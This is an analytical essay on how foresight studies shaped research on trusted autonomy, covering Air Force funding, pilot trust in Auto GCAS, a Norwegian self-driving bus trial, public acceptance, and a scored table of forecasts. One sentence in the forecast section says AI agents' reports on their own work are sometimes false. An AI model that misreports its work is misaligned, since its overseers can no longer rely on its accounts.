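The most direct evidence that *Technology Horizons* affected spending comes from its director, Werner Dahm. In January 2011, eight months after the study came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011) reported that the Air Force expected a large increase in its research budget for 2012. Dahm said the current plan was to spend the whole increase on areas the study had recommended. He called the amount "substantial" but declined to give a figure. Dahm had an interest in the study's success, and his account of the plan does not show what the Air Force later spent.

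Major General Ellen Pawlikowski, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the laboratory already had projects under way in many of the recommended areas. She expected to refocus other projects rather than end them. Dahm's team had considered only technologies that someone was already investigating, and Dahm estimated that the study highlighted perhaps 20% of the Air Force's current work. Some research on those technologies would therefore have continued without the study.

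The laboratory's interest in trust also predates *Technology Horizons*. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, lists two workshops on trust that its researchers organised in 2009, one about cyberspace and the other about vulnerabilities that arise from trust. In 2012 they held a workshop on autonomous systems with 40 experts, which led to a research initiative and several grants. *Technology Horizons* may have encouraged the shift to autonomous systems, but Lyons does not mention it. Lyons justifies the research by citing the Air Force's science strategy for 2030 and the second volume of a later study, *Autonomous Horizons*.

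By 2021, eight parts of the laboratory were doing work that they called trust research or linked to trust. Their subjects ranged from precision manufacturing and reliable data to people's attitudes towards autonomy. Borup and Konrad saw something similar in nanotechnology, a term that brought together existing work in physics, chemistry and other fields. Such a label can help researchers attract money for a common purpose, but it can also make a field seem newer and more unified than it is. For example, a study of pilots' attitudes and a proof about flight software can both be called trust research, although they have little else in common.

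In November 2015 the Air Force's chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, told a US House committee how the service was responding to another foresight report, the Defense Science Board's 2012 study of autonomy. In *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, Zacharias (2015) explained that the Air Force laboratory's 2013 strategy set out how the laboratory would support the Board's main technical recommendations. He also described a competition for autonomy projects at military laboratories as part of the response. For three years from late 2013, the Defense Department set aside $15 million a year for the competition. Seven projects won funding, and the Air Force laboratory led one of them.

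The connection between *Technology Horizons* and the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) is weaker than their titles suggest. The chief scientist's office produced both, and both argue that nobody can test every state of an autonomous system. But *Autonomous Horizons* does not list *Technology Horizons* among its 54 references, though it does cite the Defense Science Board's report and the laboratory's strategy. Staff may well have remembered the earlier study without citing it, but they could also have learned about the testing problem elsewhere, since almost all software engineers know about it.

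The two studies also use "trust" differently. *Technology Horizons* focused on trust that the Air Force could certify. Mica Endsley, the chief scientist who wrote the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, wanted airmen's trust to match a system's reliability in each situation, which is close to calibrated trust. The volume draws on several decades of psychology, including the work of Bainbridge and of Lee and See, and leaves most of the detail on verification to a later volume. *Technology Horizons* may have helped create demand for research on trust, but psychologists had already developed their own approach to the subject.

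### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic system

The laboratory's researchers studied Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it from flying into the ground. Lyons summarises three years of surveys and interviews with pilots, and links the system's rate of activations to pilots' growing experience with it.

| Year | Surveys | Interviews | Pilots' trust | Activation rate |
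|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Pilots trusted it more as they gained experience and heard about others whose lives it had saved. A video of it rescuing a student became famous among pilots. According to Zacharias, the system had saved two pilots by late 2015.

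The study cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. Engineers used the results to improve the system, so it was changing while the researchers measured trust in it. Fewer pilots also took part each year, and those who disliked the system may have been more likely to drop out. Even so, the Air Force put the system into service before most pilots trusted it highly. If it had waited for their trust, the pilots would have had no experience or rescues on which to base that trust.

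### From the 2016 review to the programme at York

The link between report and funding is better documented in the British case. On 9 November 2017, the University of York (2017) announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which would study how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. The Lloyd's Register Foundation pledged £10 million and the university £2 million for an initial five years, starting in January 2018.

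The announcement cited the foundation's 2016 review, which had identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from these systems. This fits Van Lente's theory well. The promise was that robots would bring large benefits, the requirement was that someone show they were safe, and York received the money to work out how to do so. Rolls-Royce, which hoped to see autonomous ships used worldwide, welcomed the programme. Researchers at York later developed AMLAS, the method for assuring machine-learned components, with the foundation's support.

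The review clearly gave the foundation a reason to fund York, but the announcement doesn't show what the foundation would have funded otherwise. It might have paid for similar work anyway, since safety is its purpose and York already had 30 years of experience in the field.

More recently, the Lloyd's Register Foundation announced another foresight review, on the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems, with findings due by June 2026. In the announcement, the foundation does not call it a follow-up to the 2016 review, so the only evidence that one led to the other is that they share a funder and a similar subject.

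The new review considers a much broader range of people. Its leader, Rachel Coldicutt of the research organisation Careful Industries, planned work in Britain, China, India, Kenya and South Africa, with advice from technical experts and people who have lived with the risks of AI. The review covers people who label data or work beside robots, whereas the 2016 panel included nobody listed as representing workers. It also covers the environmental effects of data centres and mining. Coldicutt argues that checks before release are not enough, because few AI systems are finished when they are released.

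Both announcements treat the spread of the technology as largely settled. York expected robots to become "pervasive", and the foundation's director of technologies, Jan Przydatek, said that AI uptake was accelerating and would inevitably affect safety. A safety charity has good reason to prepare for machines that companies are likely to install anyway. But research that starts from this assumption is less suited to examining whether an oil platform should have a drone than to making the drone safer.

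### Why a failed trial need not end a project

The technology did not clearly fail in either case, so neither is a good test of whether people find it hard to abandon a promise. A trial of a self-driving bus near Stavanger, Norway, is more useful. *Promise of the obsolete* (2020) describes the trial using interviews with the people involved and four trips on the bus. It also examines 62 responses to a public consultation on the law that made such trials possible.

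The Norwegian government expected self-driving vehicles to improve safety and make travel easier. Companies said in the consultation that the law should not hold back a technology that was already approaching. Only two respondents, a motorcyclists' union and a private individual, asked what society would gain from the tests and who would pay for them.

Three organisations, including the public transport company Kolumbus, first tested the six-seat bus for 1,800 hours on a closed track. In 2018 they put it on a 1.2-kilometre stretch of public road. The bus could legally travel at only 12 kilometres an hour, later 15, so the speed limit for other traffic was lowered from 50 to 30 and speed bumps were added. Drivers still overtook dangerously, and the old limit was soon restored. An operator had to stay on board and often took control because the bus drove so cautiously.

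The partners concluded that the bus was unsuitable because it was too slow and performed poorly in the weather conditions. One interviewee called it "an old fossil". Yet two of the three organisations joined new self-driving projects. They blamed that model of bus for the disappointment and so kept their expectations of self-driving buses, much as Borup, Brown and colleagues would predict.

The trial also turned a hope into a requirement when Kolumbus drew on it to advise a European project that was about to invite bids for new vehicles, suggesting a top speed of 50 to 60 kilometres an hour. Meanwhile, Kolumbus was running a bus service that passengers booked by phone or online. Drivers' pay made up more than half the cost of running a bus, so the company expected the service to become profitable once it could remove the driver. Some employees suggested using ordinary buses with drivers to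 find out whether people wanted such services, but the trial focused on the vehicle.

Continuing may have been reasonable. A slow bus's struggles in Norwegian rain are little evidence of what a better bus could do, and the partners learned things on the road that they had not learned on the track. Robotaxis later drove hundreds of millions of miles in American cities, so giving up on self-driving vehicles in 2018 would have been premature. But the partners could have explained away almost any result in the same way. *Promise of the obsolete* recommends that governments decide in advance what they want from automated transport and what would count as failure. For example, a trial might have to carry a set number of passengers a day, with a limit on how often the operator takes control.

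### The idea that information leads to acceptance

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2016 review warned that no market for autonomous systems would develop without public trust. Iain Forbes, who led the British government's work on self-driving vehicles, made a similar claim in the foreword to McCool (2019), *CAV public acceptability dialogue*. He wrote that Britain could be confident of the vehicles' full benefits only if it built public trust.

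This claim often comes with a simple theory about how trust develops. According to *Rejecting acceptance* (Stilgoe and Cohen, 2021), the dominant model assumes that people who become more aware of a technology will accept it and then adopt it. STOA (2019), the European Parliament's panel on technology assessment, describes a closely related "knowledge deficit model", in which people oppose a technology because they misunderstand it or have irrational fears about it. This model appeals to officials because it gives them the practical task of explaining how the technology works and what its benefits are.

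Stilgoe and Cohen object that the model treats people as users rather than citizens. Besides deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi, people may have views about who pays for changes to the roads or what happens to taxi drivers, even if they never ride in one. The crew of the oil platform may likewise want a say in whether the drone replaces the human inspectors they know.

Their other objection is that the model presumes the technology is already well defined. In Stavanger, the public had to deal with lower speed limits and speed bumps as well as a bus. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) found the same problem with self-driving cars in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, which draws on about 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others. Companies often describe a car that can drive itself anywhere, but interviewees admitted that it may depend on detailed maps, support staff and the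 behaviour of other road users. One said that a car might stop if a storm had tilted a traffic light away from the position recorded on its map. Some developers want to simplify the places where their cars drive, and residents can hardly accept or reject "self-driving cars" before they know whether their street would have to change.

The British government's own consultation offers evidence against the simple model in which information removes people's doubts. In late 2018, more than 150 people in five places each attended three workshops, where they could question specialists. Their views became more detailed, but their doubts remained. Most were positive overall, but the specialists' answers raised new questions for them. Some also rode in a self-driving pod or a highly automated car, and the experience made them think that fully automated roads were further away than they had assumed.

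Participants supported the vehicles on the condition that they were safe, affordable, available outside cities and useful to disabled people, and they wanted to know who would be responsible for failures. Many thought automation was inevitable but still believed they should influence how it happened. The organisers had planned to ask about the government's role in the technology but gave that question lower priority to make time for shared cars. This choice fits Stilgoe and Cohen's criticism, although both contributed to the exercise.

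The same concerns appear in a much larger group. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (2024) analyses written answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States. The surveys asked what came to mind when people thought of self-driving vehicles, and why anyone should or should not develop them. Respondents wrote about 27 words each on average. They often hoped the vehicles would improve safety, but they mentioned safety worries more often.

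*Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* recommends treating these answers as "social intelligence" for planning better transport rather than as errors to correct. This is sensible where people know something that engineers don't. A cyclist may know, for instance, that delivery vans block a street's cycle lane every morning, so a self-driving car will meet bicycles in the middle of the road. But 27 words can't show how strongly someone holds a view or whether they would change it, and a worry that thousands of people share can still be mistaken.

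### When information and independent checks help

Public information is more useful than critics of the deficit model can make it sound, because some fears rest on mistakes. If the crew wrongly believe that the drone records their conversations, the owner should tell them it has no microphone, and they may well stop worrying. Information also helped the F-16 pilots, who trusted Auto GCAS more once they understood why it had made its early errors.

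Independent assurance of the kind the 2016 review recommended can be useful even if it does not persuade every worker. If an inspection body's tests show that the drone is unsafe in high winds, they protect even people who never read the results.

Assurance also matters to people who can keep a product off the market. Dahm pointed out that American regulation would not allow highly autonomous aircraft to fly without proof that they worked as intended. Without that proof, an insurer might also refuse to cover a drone, or an oil company might refuse to buy one. The claim that no market will develop without trust is therefore more convincing if "trust" means the confidence of regulators, insurers and buyers rather than the opinion of the general public.

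Public information and public debate can also exist side by side. Stephanides et al. (2025) identify four perspectives on how the public relates to new infrastructure in net-zero energy projects. Two focus on whether people will accept it, and two on how institutions should respond to people's concerns. They argue that these perspectives coexist and interact, and that the later ones have not simply replaced the idea of winning acceptance. An oil company could likewise combine information and debate by explaining the drone's test results to the crew, then changing its flight times if the crew say it wakes the night shift.

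### Why a market can grow without general trust

Robotaxis have grown quickly despite the public's worries. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, about four-fifths of them in the previous 18 months. Enough people trusted self-driving cars for the service to expand in several large American cities.

A robotaxi company may be able to grow even if a small share of the public is willing to ride. Suppose only one adult in ten would ride in a city with a million adults. If those 100,000 people each took two rides a month, that would be 200,000 rides. A car that gives 20 rides a day provides about 600 a month, so the company could keep more than 300 cars busy even though a survey would find overwhelming distrust.

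Chatbots can spread even more easily, since someone can try one on a harmless question without asking a regulator or a neighbour for permission. People can also decide how much to risk each time. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical advice may still use it to shorten an email, so people can say in a survey that AI is untrustworthy and then use a chatbot without contradicting themselves.

If many people used autonomous systems while public trust stayed low, that would count against the claim that most of the public must trust these systems before a market can develop. It would not show that trust is unimportant to the people who use them. Robotaxi passengers may trust the cars while the rest of the city does not, and the worries in the British and American surveys may come mostly from people who have never had the chance to ride. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people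 how much they trust and use the cars, preferably before and after their first ride. Mileage is also an imperfect measure of demand, because robotaxis often drive empty.

Heavy use does not make a system trustworthy, since people may use a chatbot because their employer requires it, or take a robotaxi because it is the only car available late at night.

Distrust among people who don't use a technology can limit its use. In the imaginary city, the 900,000 adults who refuse to ride also vote, and some of them cycle beside the cars every day. One serious crash could lead them to demand a ban, even if passengers were satisfied. The inspection drone could likewise be removed from the platform if it injured a worker who had never wanted it there.

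## How the forecasts about trusted autonomy have turned out

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's review, published in October 2016, sorted more than 70 expected developments into three five-year periods. The first ended in October 2021 and the second in October 2026. The third runs until October 2031, so some of its developments may already have happened, but none is overdue. *Technology Horizons* looked ahead to 2030, which is also still in the future. But it also explained what was holding autonomy back, and the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft are a good test of that explanation.

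### Eleven forecasts from the 2016 review

| Group | Forecast | Period | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Short on-demand trips in cities, as a service | 2021–26 | Driverless taxis near Phoenix from 2020 and in ten cities by February 2026 | Right, slightly cautious |
| Capability | Vehicles able to navigate city streets | 2026–31 | The same taxis | Early |
| Capability | Machines that explain their plans in simple dialogue | 2026–31 | AI agents do this routinely | Early |
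| Capability | Dependable grasping and handling | 2021–26 | 96% success on one factory task, 74% on general picking and placing | Late, except on narrow tasks |
| Capability | Home robots that carry things from surface to surface | 2021–26 | Working in demonstrations, still unreliable | Probably late |
| Capability | Humanoids that do useful work for realistic periods | 2026–31 | A trial at two car plants | Open |
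| Assurance | First regulations for particular sectors | 2016–21 | Norway had legalised trials of self-driving vehicles by 2018 | Right |
| Assurance | Assurance processes for learning systems | 2021–26 | AMLAS appeared in 2021 | Right for systems that stop learning before use |
| Assurance | Validated collision avoidance for drones | 2021–26 | Technical standards in 2020 and 2022 | Partly right |
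| Acceptance | Companion robots and shared driving make the public more accepting | 2016–21 | Two well-known makers of companion robots had closed by 2019 | Impossible to score as written |
| Acceptance | Ethical frameworks and self-certification increase trust | 2026–31 | Frameworks exist, but their effect on trust is unknown | Open |

### Cars arrived before capable hands

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By February 2026 it was running in ten cities, according to Jonathan Hudgins of Google, who spoke on an Air & Space Forces Association panel (transcript published as *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, 2026).

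The 2016 review placed on-demand urban transport in an earlier period than vehicles able to navigate city streets. This order is odd because a driverless taxi has to navigate those streets. The panel may have been thinking of small shuttles on fixed routes, like the bus near Stavanger, and expected cars that could go anywhere to come later. A shuttle did come first in Stavanger, but it disappointed its operators. Robotaxis then provided on-demand transport on city streets, in cities that the company had chosen and prepared for.

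Elsewhere in the review, the Lloyd's Register Foundation made the slightly bolder forecast that in "10 years or so" people would see self-driving cars simply as cars that do not need a driver. That is roughly what has happened in a few American cities. Hudgins, who works at Google and so is not a typical passenger, described a first Waymo ride as completely normal, apart from an urge to say hello and goodbye even though there was no driver.

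The forecast about dialogue was too cautious by a wider margin. The review counted software without a body, such as programs that trade on financial exchanges, as autonomous, so AI agents qualify. They already outline their plans before starting a job and report on it afterwards, although the reports are sometimes false.

Robots that handle objects have made slower progress. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots and a trial of it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into containers. One AI model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

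The review's forecast was about useful work for "realistic periods", but the companies have not disclosed how long the robots worked, how many attempts they made or how fast they were. A robot that picked one bracket every 30 seconds would make 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fail about 38 times. Whether that counts as useful work depends on whether the robot detects and picks up dropped brackets itself or a person has to do it.

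Homes are harder, because a robot meets different objects in every one. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous model, from July 2026. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers succeeded at general picking and placing 74.2% of the time. At that rate, a robot would have about a 22% chance of clearing five things from a table without a failure, if each attempt were independent. Apollo, using human-like hands, mostly did worse. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and managed a dustpan in 32%. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time.

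These numbers may already be out of date, since DeepMind said that November's model raised success rates on some tasks by up to 100%. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid in October 2025, but planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. A robot that needs this help is still some way from the domestic help that the review expected by October 2026.

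### Assurance came roughly on time

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components, appeared in 2021, about when the review forecast that such processes would emerge. But it mainly suits models that finish learning before use, and the review raised more concern about machines that keep learning. The forecast therefore succeeded if "learning system" means the first kind, but partly failed if it means the second.

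RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, published a standard for collision avoidance on large drones in 2020 and one for smaller drones in 2022. Manufacturers can now test a system against an agreed definition of good performance, which is a large part of what "validated" ought to mean. However, the standards are not evidence that the drones now flying carry such a system.

All three assurance forecasts were easy to fulfil. One new law is enough for regulations to "start to emerge", and one published method is enough for assurance processes to do so. Neither forecast required regulators to rely on the method or companies to follow it.

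### Acceptance is hard to check at all

The review forecast that companion robots would be mass-produced and falling in price by October 2021, and that people who kept them as pets would become more accepting of robots in general. At least two companies that made small, expressive home robots, Jibo and Anki, had gone out of business by the end of 2019, which counts against the first forecast.

The second half of the forecast is a claim about cause and effect. To check it, a researcher would have needed to measure people's attitudes before and after they bought a robot, and compare them with those of similar people who had not bought one. The forecast also combined companion robots with shared control in cars. Many drivers got used to cars that steer themselves on motorways, but Uber's fatal crash in 2018 may have reduced trust in self-driving cars.

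The review expects trust to increase by 2031 because robots will follow widely accepted ethical frameworks and certify themselves. The European Commission's expert group proposed one such framework in 2019. Even if surveys in 2031 show that trust has risen, the frameworks may have contributed little, because passengers might have gained trust from taking many driverless taxi rides without incident.

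### Combat aircraft that did not wait for full verification

In 2010 the U.S. Air Force called the lack of certifiable trust the greatest technical barrier to highly autonomous machines. Sixteen years later nobody can verify every state of such a machine, but the Air Force is buying them under conditions that reduce how much it has to verify.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026. Anduril's aircraft fired a missile in July and General Atomics's in November, both at digital targets in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Both types were due to take part in an exercise in December. The Air Force planned to buy more than 150 of the aircraft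 before the end of the decade. By September its plans had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

Engineers have divided the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy, as Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, explained to the AFA panel. Flight autonomy handles takeoff, follows a route and keeps the aircraft from crashing. Mission autonomy interprets sensor data and chooses tactics, but only within the limits that the flight software sets. The Air Force therefore treats the flight software as a matter of airworthiness and can change the mission software much more freely. Helfrich wants to be able to update the mission software overnight, or even between flights. The Air Force also buys the two parts separately, and D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards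 CCA Production Contracts* that the June awards included contracts for mission software.

The division is a sensible way around the verification problem, but it covers only some of the dangers. If the mission software misidentifies a friendly jet as an enemy, the aircraft can turn towards it and line up a shot without flying unsafely, so the flight software would not intervene. A human must still make the decision to use lethal force, which Helfrich called a "red line". But if that person sees only what the mission software reports, they may approve the shot because of the same mistake.

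The Air Force has built its evidence in small steps. Developers ran the mission software thousands of times in simulation, then flew it and checked whether it behaved the same way. Their simulator also shows which inputs led to which commands, so pilots can ask why the aircraft did something and request changes. Helfrich said the software did what the team expected on recent flights. This is encouraging, but he runs the programme, and the flights covered only situations the team had thought of. Frequent updates will also keep reducing the value of earlier tests.

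Pilots at first wanted the tablet in their cockpit to show almost everything the uncrewed aircraft was doing, but with experience they asked for less and less. Helfrich's description of this change fits two explanations. The pilots may have learned which information they needed, or they may have started to watch a trusted machine less closely, as Lee and See's account of trust would predict.

Helfrich's superior, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, asked why this had taken so long when the Air Force had flown drones for decades. Helfrich answered that pilots fly the Predator and the Reaper remotely. The Global Hawk follows a planned route by itself, but people delegated only the flying. The new aircraft have to choose tactics while an enemy tries to surprise them.

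Space operators have been more cautious. Shannon Pallone, who manages command-and-control programmes for the US Space Force, told the panel that the service was not yet comfortable with letting a satellite decide by itself to dodge another object. Nobody can bring a satellite back for repairs, and a collision may leave debris in orbit for a very long time. Pallone also had to remove automation from one system until the staff using it understood how it worked, because they could not explain its answers to their superiors. *Technology Horizons* gave little reason to expect this problem, since it based trust on certification.

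The study's challenge to demonstrate trusted decision-making software in a simulated air operations centre by 2017 has had less visible effect. In February 2026 Hudgins, representing a company that sells software for such work, suggested that much of the 72-hour planning cycle in these centres still consisted of typing data and editing slides and documents. A successful demonstration would not by itself have changed what the centres do. Still, staff planning seems to have changed more slowly than the aircraft, even though it carries no risk of a crash.

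The study was right that verification would remain difficult and, so far, that people would keep control of decisions to strike. It gave less attention to how much autonomy the Air Force could use without solving the verification problem. This assessment could still change by 2030, because the combat aircraft remain in testing and no enemy has yet tried to confuse them.

### Why vague forecasts resist scoring

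The 2016 review can score high or low depending on how generously the reader interprets its forecasts. One of them is "autonomous vehicles able to navigate city streets available". A robotaxi that anyone can hail meets that description, but not if "available" means that people can buy a car that drives itself through any city.

The timing of a forecast is also hard to check when a roll-out is spread over many years. In its review, the Lloyd's Register Foundation expected urban on-demand transport to be "rolled out" in five to ten years. Waymo's first public service began four years after the review, and its San Francisco service opened fully after more than seven. Most of the world's cities still have no such service.

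Some forecasts were already true when the panel made them. The panel expected machines to help with inspection by 2021, but it also reported that they were already doing so and included a picture of an underwater vehicle inspecting oil and gas equipment. This forecast shows no foresight, so counting it as a success would inflate the review's score.

The lack of probabilities matters even when everyone agrees on what happened. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two panels had considered whether at least 10,000 homes would have a robot that fetches and carries by October 2026, and it did not happen:

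| Panel's probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |
| 55% | (0.55 − 0)² | 0.30 |

Both panels might have put "home robots fetch and carry" on a timeline, and a reader would have scored them the same, even though the first panel was badly overconfident and the second gave it close to even odds.

Grading a forecast takes judgement even when it contains numbers. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario with many checkable predictions. In February 2026, two of its writers graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario expected within 12 months would take about 18. They got 65% by grouping related predictions, but when they counted each prediction separately, the average was 75% and the median 84%. By July,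 newer data had moved their preferred estimate to about 75%. Readers can at least see how much the choice of method matters, which they can't do with the 2016 timelines.

### How other forecasts have fared

In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed predictions from the 1990s about the equipment armed forces would have by 2020, and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. The result was welcome to the laboratory, which plans long-term research.

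Armed forces usually remember their successful forecasts and not their failed ones. For example, the preface to *Technology Horizons* credits Theodore von Kármán's 1945 study with calling for supersonic aircraft, air defence systems and ballistic missiles, but does not mention anything the study got wrong.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy has checked the forecasts in the country's early Delphi surveys. After 20 years or more, roughly two-thirds of the predicted developments had happened at least partly, but well under half had happened fully. The 2016 review's forecasts would probably have a similar record, with many partial successes, each open to some dispute.

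Forecasts have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

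The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

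Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Todd's examples of faster-than-expected change are mainly tests, company revenue and the use of AI at work, and the forecasts cover a year or two instead of ten or twenty. The examples therefore do not show that forecasts about robots were too slow.

Both enthusiasts and confident critics of technology can be wrong. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu refers to a 2022 review that found futurists' predictions generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. danluu then checks the predictions of the AI sceptic Ed Zitron, who described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but Meta's revenue rose by 22% the following year.

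### Whether the three groups erred in different directions

Of the 2016 review's six capability forecasts, two came true early, one was about right, two were late and one is still open. Its assurance forecasts were right or partly right, but they were modest. Neither acceptance forecast has a clear result, so that group shows no tendency either way. The review therefore does not show the pattern one might expect from engineers, of being too hopeful about what machines will do and underestimating how long it takes to prove them safe and win people over.

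The timing of the scoring also distorts the comparison. Both early arrivals were forecast for the period that ends in 2031, and both late ones for the period that ended in October 2026. A forecast for 2031 cannot be late yet, so scoring the review now makes its long-range forecasts look too cautious. The humanoids may also turn out to be late, but that won't be known until 2031. The comparison also covers only eleven of more than 70 items, and a selection with more about farms and hospitals could easily change the balance.

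The clearest difference is within the capability group, where driving and conversation came early and grasping and housework came late. The reason may be that driving, though physical, mostly requires a robotaxi to perceive, decide and avoid contact, while a home robot has to handle objects such as wet glasses and rubbish bags. This fits Kott and Perconti's finding that people predict information technology better than physical effects, and Todd's finding that recent forecasts of software were too slow. The explanation is only a guess, since it rests on two examples on each side, but the next few years will test it. If it is right, the owner of the oil platform should expect software that finds cracks and plans repairs well before a robot that can climb the structure and weld them.
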